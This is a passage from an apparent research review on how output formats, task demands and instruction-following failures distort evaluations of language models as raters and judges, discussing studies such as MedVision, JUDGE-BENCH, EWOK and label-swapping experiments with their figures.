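The most direct way to find out is to recover the answers that a strict parser rejected. MedVision's original parser accepted a measurement only if the model had put it between two answer tags, so a model that measured correctly could still fail by writing "Answer:" before the numbers instead. In MedVision's *LLM-judge output parsing*, a second language model searched every response for a stated answer without seeing the image or the correct measurement. It had to quote the passage containing the answer, and a program then found the quote in the original response and copied the digits from there, which kept the second model from adding numbers of its own. Answers that the strict parser had accepted stayed unchanged.

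This raised the success rate from 77.0% to 89.7% on the tumour task, from 73.8% to 90.1% on angles and distances, and from 93.4% to 98.4% on locating organs and tumours. On the tumour task, the strict parser had rejected a larger share of responses from Llama 3.2 11B than from any other model, and that model's success rate rose from 14.5% to 97.9%. "Success" means only that a program could read the answer, whether or not it was right, and the answers were to measurement questions rather than ratings.

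The strict parser had missed answers from Llama 3.2 11B, but most of the recovered tumour measurements were poor. Yao and colleagues, who included recovered answers in their results, found that the model was within 10% of the correct size for only 0.7% of the tumours. InternVL3 38B, which always gave a readable answer, reached 0.2%. The task was hard, but Gemma 4 31B, the best model without special training, reached 16.8%, and a 7-billion-parameter model that the researchers had trained for the task reached 23.5%.

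A test of medical reasoning led to a similar conclusion using a different method. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) introduced MedEvidence, a set of 284 questions about the effects of treatments. Each question comes from a systematic review, in which experts weigh all the relevant studies on a topic. The models got the same studies and had to choose one of five conclusions: higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect or insufficient data. Any answer that didn't exactly match one of these labels counted as wrong.

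Eight of the 24 models gave valid answers to fewer than 60% of the questions. OpenBioLLM 8B gave none, so its accuracy was 0%, when guessing would have got about 20%. Such a score doesn't measure medical judgment. The rule also penalised strong models. DeepSeek V3, the most accurate model, correctly answered "Lower" to a question about infant deaths but put asterisks around the word, and the researchers list this as an instruction-following failure. Their own prompt also put asterisks around the names of the answer fields.

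Even among valid answers, only 58.1% were correct on average, so format was not the whole cause. A model that gives 60% valid answers and gets 58.1% of those right has an accuracy of 35%. If it answered every question in the right format and judged no better, it would reach 58%, not far below DeepSeek V3's 62.4%, assuming the unanswered questions were no harder than the others. Format failures could therefore account for much of the difference between the weak and the strong models, but not for the strongest model's errors on more than a third of the questions.

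This affects one of the main findings of Polzak and colleagues, that further training on medical texts does not improve accuracy and often lowers it. All four medical models in the test were among the eight with fewer than 60% valid answers. The extra training may therefore have weakened only their ability to follow the answer format, or it may have harmed their medical judgment too. It is also unclear why the medical model HuatuoGPT-o1 70B gained 24.8 percentage points when it received the abstracts of the studies instead of the full articles. The researchers attribute such gains to difficulty with long texts, but a shorter text could make it easier to weigh the evidence or simply to keep to the requested format.

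#### Ratings in JUDGE-BENCH

The broadest comparison for ratings themselves is JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with human judgments of more than 70,000 items. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) had 11 models judge these items, mostly with the instructions given to the human raters. They added a list of the allowed answers and a request not to explain. They also limited responses to 25 tokens for open models and 5 for proprietary ones, so a model that began with an explanation might never reach its rating. Eight models gave valid responses at least 99% of the time, compared with 95% for Command R, 84% for OLMo 7B and 70% for Starling 7B.

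Bavaresco and colleagues replaced each invalid response with a random choice from the allowed ratings, so that all models had the same number of judgments. This hardly matters for most models, but it makes some of the lowest scores almost meaningless. When asked to rate the quality of recipes, Starling 7B gave a valid response only 11% of the time, so the other 89% of its ratings were random. Its average correlation with human ratings was 0.04. If the random ratings had the same mean and spread as the valid ones, even perfect judgment would have produced a correlation of only 0.11.

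By the formula, Starling 7B may have judged well despite a low score on one test, in which it had to decide which of two responses followed an instruction better. On the ordinary version of this test, it gave a valid answer 33% of the time and reached a kappa of 0.28, compared with 0.84 for GPT-4o, the best model. Dividing 0.28 by 0.33 gives an estimated kappa of 0.85 for the valid answers alone. This estimate is very uncertain. The ordinary version has only 100 items, so the estimate rests on about 33 valid answers and could easily be off by 0.3. Starling may also have answered the easier items. On a harder version, in which the worse response is designed to look better, its kappa was −0.12, and correcting for invalid answers would only make this more negative.

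Low valid-response rates don't always explain low agreement. GPT-4o gave valid responses to only 35% of the items in a dataset that asked models to judge how serious medical questions were and how risky the answers were. Many models refused, explained or tried to help the person who had asked. GPT-4o's kappa was 0.01, and Bavaresco and colleagues note that replacing invalid responses with random ones helped to lower the scores on this dataset. But Llama 3.1 70B gave valid responses 96% of the time and Mistral 7B almost always did, and both had a kappa of −0.03. Dividing GPT-4o's kappa by 0.35 to adjust for the random replacements would raise it only to 0.03.

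Mistral 7B gave almost no invalid responses on any dataset, yet its agreement with people was often weak. Its average correlation with human ratings was 0.26 for news summaries and 0.28 for recipes, compared with 0.59 and 0.78 for GPT-4o. Handling invalid responses differently could not change these results. Mistral either judged these texts less well or gave valid ratings that did not follow the instructions.

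## Are small and untuned models hit hardest?

Several of the models that did badly on JUDGE-BENCH had only about 7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Their low scores may reflect trouble following the rating instructions more than poor judgment.

Similarly, developmental psychologists often attribute a child's failure on a test to task demands, such as a confusing question or a tempting response that the child can't hold back.

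A task demand is work that a test requires but isn't meant to measure, which distinguishes it from the difficulty of the skill being tested. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder because they require more arithmetic, whereas turning the sums into stories adds a task demand, reading. Similarly, concreteness is harder to rate when words are almost equally concrete, whereas an unfamiliar scale adds a task demand.

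*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) found that models show less knowledge of language when asked about it than when researchers measure the probabilities they give to words and sentences. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) examined whether task demands, such as having to answer a question, lower the performance of weak models most. If they do, the demand gap, the difference in performance between a low-demand and a high-demand test of the same ability, should be largest for small models, whereas if small models simply knew less, they might do equally badly on both tests.

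### Four abilities, each tested in two ways

Hu and Frank tested 13 base models from five families, all dating from 2023 or early 2024, with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. Since none of the models were tuned, the results concern only size and amount of training.

| Ability | High-demand test | Low-demand test |
|---|---|---|
| Analogies (completing a grid of digits) | Write the missing digits | Give the right digits a higher probability than the other options |
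| Reflective reasoning (resisting a tempting wrong answer) | Write the answer | Give the right answer a higher probability than the tempting one |
| Word prediction (the last word of a passage) | Predict the word after a prompt that asks what comes next | Predict the word directly after the passage |
| Grammaticality | Choose "1" or "2" when asked which sentence is more correct | Give the grammatical sentence a higher probability |

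In one reflective reasoning problem, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat's correct price is $1.50, but the tempting answer is $3.

In the high-demand grammaticality test, the researchers checked whether "1" or "2" had the higher probability as the next token, and repeated the question with the sentences in the opposite order. A model could get full marks even if it would have written more questions instead of a number, so visible failures to answer could not have caused the gap.

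Hu and Frank measured most of the gaps in log odds, the natural logarithm of the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones. On this scale, a gain of a few percentage points is larger near 100% than near 50%. Increases from 60% to 80% and from 75% to 89% are both about 1. For word prediction, they used the difference in the logarithm of the right word's probability.

To test whether the gap depends on size, they fitted a regression that can be written in simplified form as:

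log odds of a right answer = a + b × size + d × method + g × size × method

If method is 1 for the low-demand test and 0 for the high-demand test, the demand gap equals d + g × size, where g is the interaction between size and method. The gap shrinks with size if g is negative and is the same for all sizes if g is zero, so the test of the hypothesis is whether g differs from zero. The full regression also lets the effects vary between model families.

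The gap shrank significantly for word prediction (p = 0.005), analogies (p = 0.009) and grammaticality (p = 0.046), but not for reflective reasoning. The grammaticality result is the most relevant to ratings, because the model has to follow a question and express a judgment as a number. It is also the weakest of the three, and would not be significant under a strict correction for four tests, which requires a p-value below 0.0125.

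The Pythia models were an exception. Their gap was about the same at every size on the two reasoning tasks and on grammaticality. The OLMo models' gap was also fairly flat on grammaticality. When asked which sentence was correct, models from both families were right close to 50% of the time, which is what guessing would achieve. Hu and Frank speculate that Pythia differed because it had roughly a tenth as much training text as the other models.

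The amount of training does seem to matter. Hu and Frank also tested ten versions of OLMo 7B, saved at different points in training, on analogies and word prediction. Both abilities appeared earlier in the low-demand tests. When the model only had to continue a passage, its predictions of the last word soon stopped improving much, but when a prompt asked for the word, they kept improving. The interaction between training and test method was significant for both abilities, and model size can't explain it because all ten versions had the same number of parameters.

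#### What else could produce a gap

Different chances of guessing correctly may explain part of the gap on the reasoning tasks. A model that guesses gets about half of the two-option questions right, but it will rarely write a correct answer such as "$1.50" by chance. The grammaticality comparison doesn't have this problem, since guessing gets 50% on both tests.

An easier test can also pass models that lack the ability being tested. On reflective reasoning questions, large models strongly preferred the tempting wrong answer. Small models slightly preferred the right answer to the tempting one, but they strongly preferred some other, unusual answer to both. The forced choice left out those other answers, so a small model could pass without doing the reasoning, perhaps only because it hadn't learned the common mistake.

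A model can also show no gap because it lacks the ability being tested and guesses on both tests. A demand gap can therefore be interpreted only if the low-demand score is clearly above chance, and even then it shows only that the models did better on one test than on the other. Hu and Frank classified the demands by intuition, for instance by how closely a test resembles the models' training, and did not measure them inside the models.

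### The same rating for every scenario

*Elements of World Knowledge (EWOK)* (Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues, 2024) used an actual rating scale. Its dataset of about 4,400 items tests basic knowledge of the physical and social world. Each item has two contexts and two statements, and each statement fits only one context. For example, a piano in front of Ali ends up on Ali's right if Ali turns left, and on Ali's left if Ali turns right.

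The researchers had 20 models, mostly base models, rate how much each combination of context and statement made sense, from 1 ("makes no sense") to 5 ("makes perfect sense"). Human participants saw the same instructions. A rater passed a comparison by rating a statement higher in the context it fits. In a low-demand version, a model passed if it gave the statement a higher probability after the right context than after the wrong one.

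The researchers made the rating task as easy as they could. They included two examples in the prompt and restricted the output to a number from 1 to 5, which raised the valid-response rate to 100%. Yet many models gave every scenario the same number, a failure that the valid-response rate does not show.

How bad this looks depends on how the evaluator scores ties. Ivanova and colleagues normally gave ties half credit, so a model that always answered "1" scored 50%, the same as guessing. The table shows the results when ties earned no credit.

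| Model | Ratings, base | Ratings, tuned | Probability, base | Probability, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPT-7B | 2% | 10% | 73% | 75% |
| MPT-30B | 31% | 31% | 76% | 77% |
| Falcon-7B | 0.3% | 0.5% | 72% | 72% |
| Falcon-40B | 22% | 35% | 78% | 80% |
| Llama 3 8B | 20% | not tested | 75% | not tested |
| Llama 3 70B | 59% | not tested | 78% | not tested |

MPT-7B scored only about four points below Llama 3 70B when measured by probability, but 57 points below it when measured by ratings. An evaluator who had only the ratings would conclude that MPT-7B has almost no world knowledge.

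The very low scores come from ties rather than from wrong guesses. Two numbers drawn at random from 1 to 5 are in the right order 40% of the time, in the wrong order 40% of the time, and equal 20% of the time. Random ratings would therefore match or beat every model in the table except Llama 3 70B. This also makes the stricter scoring a poor way to rank the models. Mistral 7B scored higher than Falcon-40B on ratings, but its 40% is no better than random.

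People did not have this trouble. In a pilot study, some participants rated the scenarios and others chose the context that made more sense, and the two sets of results correlated at 0.96. The pilot had only 30 participants and covered only social relations, but it suggests that the form of the answer hardly matters for people here. In the main study, human ratings were right 95% of the time, so the rating task itself was not badly designed.

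Tuning had a less consistent effect than size. Tuning raised Falcon-40B's score by 14 points and MPT-7B's by 8, but barely changed the scores in the other two pairs. Ivanova and colleagues chose only tuned models that did not require a special prompt format, so these may not represent tuned models in general.

Word associations alone are unlikely to explain why models scored above 70% when tested with probability scores. A simple word-similarity program got only 39% right, and a statement's general likelihood can't help, because the same statement appears in both contexts. Some of the models' success may still depend on which words tend to occur together. Models did better on items that the program also got right, and worse on longer items, while people were affected little or not at all.

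### Newer models, with and without tuning

More recent work supports the effect of size. In *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, Chen and Jumelet (2026) compared base and tuned versions of models from six families, including Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, on 121,305 pairs of sentences in 101 languages. One sentence in each pair has an agreement error, such as a singular verb with a plural subject. They checked which sentence each model gave the higher probability, and also asked the models to choose between them by answering "1" or "2".

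In the seven languages with the most text on the web, the gap for base versions of Gemma 3 fell from 47 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 7 at 27 billion. For the tuned versions, it fell from 23 to 4. Larger models therefore had less trouble with the question, and at the smallest size the tuned model's gap was about half the base model's.

This did not happen in the 36 languages with the least text, such as Gothic and Wolof. The gap for tuned versions of Gemma 3 was 4 points at the smallest size and 5 at the largest. These models' probability scores were already near chance, so their scores could not fall much further when they were asked a question. The small gaps don't mean they were especially good at answering questions about Gothic.

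The smaller gap after tuning is also less encouraging than it looks. The table shows the average share of correct answers across all 101 languages.

| Model | Probability, base | Asked, base | Probability, tuned | Asked, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 77% | 50% | 68% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 84% | 73% | 79% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 55% | 79% | 57% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 77% | 64% | 75% | 54% |
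| Qwen 3 8B | 72% | 70% | 78% | 51% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 86% | 84% | 76% | 82% |

Tuning reduced Gemma 3 1B's gap by about 14 points, but only 5 came from better answers. The other 9 came from a lower probability score. The model may have lost some grammatical knowledge in tuning. However, Chen and Jumelet presented the sentences to tuned models in a chat format and to base models as plain text, so the format difference could also have lowered the probability scores.

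Tuning can make prompted answers worse, as it did for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model. Its prompted accuracy fell from 70% to 51%, although its probability score rose. A model that always answered "1" would get about 50%, because the grammatical sentence came first about half the time. Chen and Jumelet had switched off the tuned models' ability to reason before answering, which may have put those models at a disadvantage. Tuning did not lower the prompted accuracy of the 14-billion-parameter version.

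The Gemma 3 comparison also shows how much prompted answers can exaggerate the effect of size on judgment. The base model with 27 billion parameters was 24 points more accurate than the one with 1 billion when the models had to answer a question, and 7 points more accurate when the researchers compared probabilities. The larger model was better at judging grammar, but most of its 24-point lead may have come from handling the question better.

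In *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) found a similar pattern in English with a yes-or-no question. They asked about each sentence separately and counted a pair as correct if the probability of "Yes" was higher for the grammatical sentence than for the ungrammatical one. The small Gemma 4 E4B base model scored 77% by sentence probability but only 53% with the question. The Gemma 4 31B base model scored slightly higher with the question (81%) than by sentence probability (77%). After tuning, its score with the question rose to 88%, but its score by sentence probability fell to 59%. White and Arase suggest that tuning makes the probability of a bare sentence depend more on what suits a dialogue and less on grammar.

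A small base model doesn't always fail when asked, though. With the yes-or-no question, the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B scored 80% and 82%, higher than when they were scored by sentence probabilities. The scoring probably helped, because a model that tends to answer "Yes" to everything can still pass if it gives "Yes" a slightly higher probability for the better sentence. The same Llama model got only 55% in Chen and Jumelet's work, where it had to choose "1" or "2". The two tests used different sentences and languages, so the form of the answer may not explain the whole difference. Tuning did not help Qwen2.5 7B, which scored 79% with the yes-or-no question afterwards.

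Even if a model closes the demand gap by doing well on both tests, its prompted answers may not report the same knowledge that its probabilities reflect. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, 2025) found high accuracy with both methods across 21 open models, but a model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than would be expected from another model with nearly the same knowledge.

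#### When the low-demand test gives the lower score

Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) found in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* that the low-demand test comes closer to a model's full ability mainly for small models, which makes the demand gap harder to interpret. They tested 95 base and tuned models, with 0.1 billion to 104 billion parameters, on 88,910 multiple-choice questions, mostly about science and common sense. In the low-demand version, they turned each possible answer into a statement and checked which statement the model gave the highest probability. In the high-demand version, the model had to reply with the letter of the right answer.

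Small models often did much worse when they had to answer questions than when they were scored on the probabilities they gave to statements, as the demand gap predicts. But as models got larger, accuracy on the questions rose steeply and ended up far higher than accuracy on the statements, which improved only slowly. Prompting became the better method at a smaller size for tuned models than for base models. Comparing the probabilities of statements therefore underestimates what a large model can do. It doesn't let the model see the options together, and it penalises true statements with unusual wording.

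In a control on 51 of the models, Bondielli and colleagues also showed the question and all the options but measured the probability of each option instead of reading a written reply. If small models knew the answers and only failed to write an allowed letter, their scores should have risen to reflect what they knew. But accuracy still rose with size about as steeply as it did with written replies, so the output format was apparently not the main obstacle for small models. They may have had trouble using the question and its list of options, or the question may have required knowledge that the statement test does not.

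Models sometimes do poorly even when task demands are removed. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested 41 open models on stories in which one character moves an object, sometimes while another character is away. Each story ended with an unfinished sentence such as "John thinks the book is in the", and the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to the two possible locations. The models didn't have to interpret a question or choose a label, but they averaged only 56% correct, compared with 50% for guessing. The best model reached 75%, and people reached 83%.

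Scores on these stories rose by about 8 points for each tenfold increase in parameters, while tuning had no significant effect. The small models' low scores can't be due to trouble following instructions, because there were none. The models still had to keep track of who saw what, so the test isn't free of other demands. But a small model that does badly on it is more likely to lack the ability than one that fails only when it has to give a rating.

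## How can one tell that a valid rating ignored the instructions?

An evaluator can keep the item the same, change the instruction and check whether the rating changes as it should. If a model rates "justice" 1 on a scale from abstract to concrete, and still rates it 1 after the scale is reversed, the description of the scale apparently had no effect. This method is more direct than measuring a demand gap, which shows that a model does better on one test than on another, but not what it did with the instructions in either.

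Evaluators change the instruction in four main ways. The table shows what each would mean for "justice", which a model has rated 1 for concreteness.

| Change | New instruction | What a model that follows it does |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the scale | 1 now means concrete and 5 means abstract | Answers 5 |
| Swap the criterion | Rate how familiar the word is, from 1 to 5 | Gives a high rating, since most people know the word |
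| Rename the labels | Answer "lake" for abstract words and "river" for concrete ones | Answers "lake" |
| Remove the instruction | None, only the word | Has no particular reason to answer 1 |

The first three changes reveal something only if the old and new instructions call for different answers. Most people would rate "blackbird" as both concrete and familiar, so a 5 under both instructions doesn't show which criterion the model applied.

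### Asking for the wrong answer

Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, used an extreme version of this method. They tested five instruction-tuned Qwen3.5 models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on three tasks. Each model first got the ordinary instruction and then one that conflicts with it:

- In multiple-choice questions, the model had to choose an incorrect option.
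- When judging whether a text was positive or negative, it had to give the opposite label.
- In arithmetic problems, it had to return twice the correct answer.

None of these tasks uses a rating scale, but the second comes close, because the model assigns a label to a text.

Their main measure is the Instruction-Following Failure Rate. It is the share of items solved under the ordinary instruction on which the model still gives the normal answer after the instruction has changed:

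failure rate = items with the normal correct answer under both instructions / items with the correct answer under the ordinary instruction

Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 questions and, when told to choose a wrong option, still chooses the right one on 60 of those 80. Its rate of failure to follow the instruction is 75%. The other 20 questions don't count, because a model that can't find the right answer will often choose a wrong one by mistake, which would look the same as following the instruction.

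The table gives the failure rates in per cent, averaged over three wordings of each instruction.

| Dataset | 0.8B | 2B | 4B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Choose a wrong option** | | | | | |
| RACE-Middle (reading comprehension) | 95.7 | 98.0 | 80.7 | 25.1 | 4.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 79.8 | 92.1 | 36.1 | 20.1 | 0.5 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 70.6 | 83.6 | 30.8 | 15.7 | 1.4 |
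| **Give the opposite label** | | | | | |
| Multi-class Sentiment (social media) | 95.7 | 89.8 | 29.5 | 20.0 | 2.7 |
| Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | 93.6 | 84.1 | 36.8 | 49.9 | 8.6 |
| FinancialPhraseBank (financial news) | 97.7 | 94.1 | 32.5 | 57.3 | 2.4 |
| **Double the answer** | | | | | |
| MAWPS | 60.8 | 24.2 | 25.2 | 4.2 | 5.6 |
| Calc-asdiv-a | 60.1 | 24.2 | 29.7 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| MultiArith | 60.7 | 21.5 | 19.9 | 5.2 | 17.7 |

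On RACE-Middle, the rate fell from 95.72% for the smallest model to 4.15% for the largest. The smallest model could do the task, since it answered 70% of the questions correctly under the ordinary instruction, but it kept doing that task when the instruction asked for something else.

In the first two tasks, every failure to follow the instruction still produced a valid answer, because Farajidizaji and Raina limited the model to a fixed set of answers. They compared the scores it gave to the four option letters, or to the words "positive" and "negative", as the next token, and took the highest. Even a model that disregarded the instruction almost every time would therefore have had a valid-response rate of 100%.

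A model can even look competent because it ignores the instruction. On the social media texts, the smallest model gave the true label 88% of the time when asked for it, and 89% of the time when asked for the opposite. An evaluator who saw only the labels would correctly conclude that the model is good at recognising sentiment, but might also assume that it was following the instruction. Ordinary evaluations can't test that assumption, because the model would give the same labels without the instruction.

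#### What the failure rate leaves out

A low failure rate is weaker evidence than a high one. A model that picked one of four options at random would have a failure rate of 25%, almost exactly the 9-billion-parameter model's rate on RACE-Middle. With two labels, random picking gives 50%, which is close to the same model's rate on film reviews. Random picking may also explain why the smallest model seemed to follow instructions better than the next larger one on all three multiple-choice sets. If its answers are less stable, some will change at random, and these changes count as compliance.

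In arithmetic, the rate falls whenever the model returns a number other than the normal answer, even if that number is a calculation error. The 2-billion-parameter model solved only 40% of the MAWPS problems under the ordinary instruction, so some of the answers that appeared to comply may have been errors. Counting correctly doubled answers would distinguish compliance from error.

The wording of the instruction also mattered, especially for medium-sized models. For the 9-billion-parameter model on financial news, the failure rate averaged 57% across the three wordings, with a standard deviation of 47 points. Three percentages can vary that much only if one is below 7% and another is above 84%. So the model nearly always followed the instruction in one wording and seldom in another, and a test with a single wording could have led to the conclusion that it follows the instruction or that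 it doesn't.

The result for MultiArith breaks the trend with size. The largest model solved 97% of these 180 problems, more than any other model, but returned the undoubled answer on 17.7% of those it had solved (about 31 problems), compared with 5.2% (about 7) for the 9-billion-parameter model. The largest model's exact rate is uncertain because the standard deviation across wordings was 9 points. The smallest model's rate is unreliable because it could solve only about 16 of the problems.

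Farajidizaji and Raina tested a single model family with its reasoning mode switched off. They note that their measures show when a model fails to follow an instruction but not why.

### Reversing the scale or the criterion

For ratings on a scale, the simplest change is to reverse the numbers and leave the descriptions alone. The evaluator subtracts each second-round score from 6 to convert it back to the original scale, then compares it with the first-round score. The table shows how four imaginary models would rate "justice" and "blackbird".

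| Behaviour | Original scale | Reversed scale | After converting back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the descriptions | 1, 5 | 5, 1 | 1, 5 |
| Judges the words but ignores the descriptions | 1, 5 | 1, 5 | 5, 1 |
| Always answers 5 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 1, 1 |
| Always answers 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

The second model's ratings have a strong negative correlation between rounds, which reveals the failure and also shows that the model can tell the words apart. The model that always answers 3 passes the test because 3 is the midpoint whichever way the scale runs, so an evaluator needs to check separately for constant ratings.

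Partial failures lower the correlation gradually. A model might apply the reversed descriptions to a share q of the words and the old direction to the rest. If its ratings average 3 and it makes no other errors, the correlation between rounds is q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1. A correlation of 0.8 would then mean that the model used the old direction for one word in ten.

*Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) applied this test to models that grade text under a rubric, a list describing what each score means. Because a model may give slightly different scores each time, the paper compared each judge's agreement with itself after the reversal with its agreement when nothing had changed. A drop of more than 0.02 counted as a violation. GPT-4o mini had the largest drop of any judge on three of the benchmarks. Reversing the numbers didn't improve agreement in any of the 35 combinations of judge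 and benchmark. Not all 35 were necessarily violations, since a drop between 0 and 0.02 is within the noise. But if the descriptions alone determined the scores, one would expect agreement to rise in some combinations.

Reversing the criterion itself can have a much larger effect. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) sampled 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a test of how well models answer health questions, with responses written by Gemma and Llama models. Mistral 7B rewrote each grading criterion to mean the opposite, and the researchers inspected the results by hand. Because the response stayed the same, the judge should have reversed its verdict each time, but it did so for only 16.8% of the pairs of original and reversed criteria with Gemma responses and 32.2% of those with Llama responses.

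Some unchanged verdicts may be correct. If the original criterion is "advises the patient to see a doctor" and the reversed one is "advises the patient not to see a doctor", a response that never mentions doctors fails both. An exact negation, such as "does not advise the patient to see a doctor", avoids this overlap. But cases where the same verdict is correct for both criteria would have to be very common to account for more than two thirds of the verdicts.

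### Renaming the labels

Another way to change the instruction is to keep the criterion and change only the words that the model has to answer with. Li, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation*, did this with nine datasets, each of which sorts texts or pairs of texts into two classes. A verbalizer is the rule that assigns an answer word to each class. For film reviews, they used three kinds:

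- **Natural:** answer "positive" for a positive review and "negative" for a negative one, or use 1 and 0, or "yes" and "no".
- **Neutral:** answer "foo" for a positive review and "bar" for a negative one, or use other unrelated pairs such as "lake" and "river".
- **Unnatural:** answer "negative" for a positive review and "positive" for a negative one, or swap the other natural pairs.

They used every neutral pair both ways round so that a model's preference for the word "foo" would cancel out. They took 100 examples from each dataset for each verbalizer.

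Neutral labels are a gentler test and perhaps more relevant to ratings, because the numbers on a scale are also partly arbitrary. Smaller models did worse with neutral labels than with natural ones, although the texts were equally hard to judge. The difference shrank as model size increased and almost disappeared for OpenAI's text-davinci-003, ChatGPT and GPT-4. These models could evidently use a rule that appeared only in the prompt.

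Model size helped less consistently with unnatural labels. Flan-T5 and OPT-IML, two families of instruction-tuned models, scored well below the 50% expected from guessing, and the larger OPT-IML model did worse than the smaller one. ChatGPT scored 11.8 points lower with unnatural labels than with natural ones, and GPT-4 scored 15.7 points lower.

When told to swap the original class names, such as "positive" and "negative", even ChatGPT and GPT-4 averaged only about 50% accuracy. Li and colleagues compare this to random guessing, but the results for individual datasets show that the models weren't guessing. They followed the instruction on some tasks and almost completely ignored it on others, which brought the average near 50%. On one set of film reviews, ChatGPT did 1 point better with swapped labels than with natural ones, and GPT-4 did 5 points worse. On SICK, where the model has to decide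 whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, their accuracy fell by 96 and 99 points, to at most 4% and 1%.

An accuracy near zero is much more informative than one near 50%. When the instruction reverses two labels, a model can be wrong on nearly every item only if it tells the items apart nearly perfectly and then uses the labels in their usual sense. This is strong evidence that the model can judge the items but didn't follow the instruction. A model at 50% may be guessing, giving every item the same label, or following the instruction half the time.

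Li and colleagues suggest that swapping labels is harder when the judgment itself takes more reasoning. Asking the models to reason step by step helped on the inference tasks. But the type of task can't be the whole explanation. On one paraphrase recognition dataset, both GPT-4 and ChatGPT coped with swapped labels, but on another only GPT-4 did.

### What people do with misleading instructions

Calling such results failures assumes that people would follow the instruction. Webson, Loo and colleagues checked this assumption in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023). Their main task was inference, which meant judging whether a statement was true given a passage. In some versions, they replaced this question with a different one, such as whether the passage was sports news or whether the statement meant the same as the passage.

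They chose the texts so that the two questions had opposite answers. In one item, the passage explains that a male rabbit is a buck and a female rabbit is a doe, and the statement is that a female rabbit is a buck. A person asked whether the two texts have lots of words in common should answer "yes", but anyone who answers the inference question instead will say "no".

The researchers collected 597 responses online and excluded 93 people who finished too quickly. Each person saw only one test item, so they couldn't work out from earlier items what the researchers wanted. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Flan-T5 and T0++. T0++ is related to T0, the model whose story ratings hardly depended on the story.

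People mostly answered the question they were asked. When it asked whether the statement had the same meaning as the passage, none of them gave the answer that fits the inference question. T0++ and GPT-4 gave that answer every time, and Flan-T5 and GPT-3.5 gave it 60% of the time. Across all the misleading questions, GPT-4 came closest to people, but its behaviour varied a lot between questions. Each question had only five items, so the figures for single questions are rough.

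When the inference question and the new question have opposite correct answers, a model that answers the inference question gives the same answer as one that tries to answer the new question and gets it wrong. To separate these cases in people, Webson and colleagues followed the test item with four control items, two for each kind of question. The 238 participants who got both controls for the misleading questions right followed the misleading instruction even more strictly than the rest. The 384 who got both inference controls right behaved much like the whole group, so being bad at the inference task was not why people avoided it.

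#### When there is no useful instruction

The result was different when the sentence between the two texts gave no instruction and only complained about grammatical inflections. People still answered the inference question correctly 79% of the time, compared with 83% for T0++ and Flan-T5, 75% for GPT-4 and 67% for GPT-3.5. People also guess the likely task when nobody tells them what it is. This weakens an argument from earlier work by two of the same researchers, which had treated good performance without a useful instruction as a sign that models don't use instructions as people do.

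If a model gives the same rating with and without instructions, it may have ignored them, or it may have correctly guessed their content when they were missing. One can tell which happened only by changing the instructions so that they call for a different rating.

People also reinterpret instructions that seem to make no sense. In a small pilot, students judged 32 items in a row. One student, who had to say whether sentences were grammatical, found that nearly all of them were and concluded that grammar might include whether the sentence was true. A model that replaces an odd instruction with a more sensible one may be doing something that some people would also do.

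### How much do detailed criteria change the scores?

Evaluators often write long rubrics because they believe the rubrics control what a model measures. In *Evaluating the Evaluator* (2025), Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues tested this belief by adding instructions in steps. The generic prompt was only a request to rate a text's quality from 1 to 5. The next prompt added the name of a criterion, such as "logicality". The full prompt also defined the criterion and described each score, from a story "full of absurd things" to one that fits common sense completely. They compared the scores with human ratings on 34 criteria from eight datasets, including summaries, conversations, stories and solutions to reasoning problems.

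The table shows Pearson correlations with human ratings. The first row gives the mean for the six models that received all three prompts, and the last three rows give results for single criteria across models.

| | Generic | Criterion named | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
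| Harmlessness | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Completeness | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Metacognition | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.33 |

Most of the models' agreement with human ratings remained when the prompt didn't say what to rate. One reason is that human ratings on different criteria overlap. A fluent summary is often relevant too, so a general impression of quality will correlate with almost any criterion. GPT-4 Turbo's correlation with human ratings was 0.47 with the full rubric and 0.41 without any criterion, so an evaluator who saw only the first figure could easily give the rubric too much credit.

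Full rubrics helped more with unusual criteria. The correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.34 on a set of stories rated for qualities such as how well they follow common sense, and it nearly doubled for harmlessness. These gains would be hard to explain if the models had ignored the rubric altogether.

The small average gain doesn't prove that the models ignored the rubric elsewhere. GPT-4 Turbo may already understand a word like "fluency" much as the human raters did, so a definition adds nothing. A correlation with human ratings can also stay the same while many individual scores change, some towards the human ratings and others away from them. Comparing a model's scores with and without the rubric would measure the rubric's influence directly.

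### Does the overall verdict follow from the criteria?

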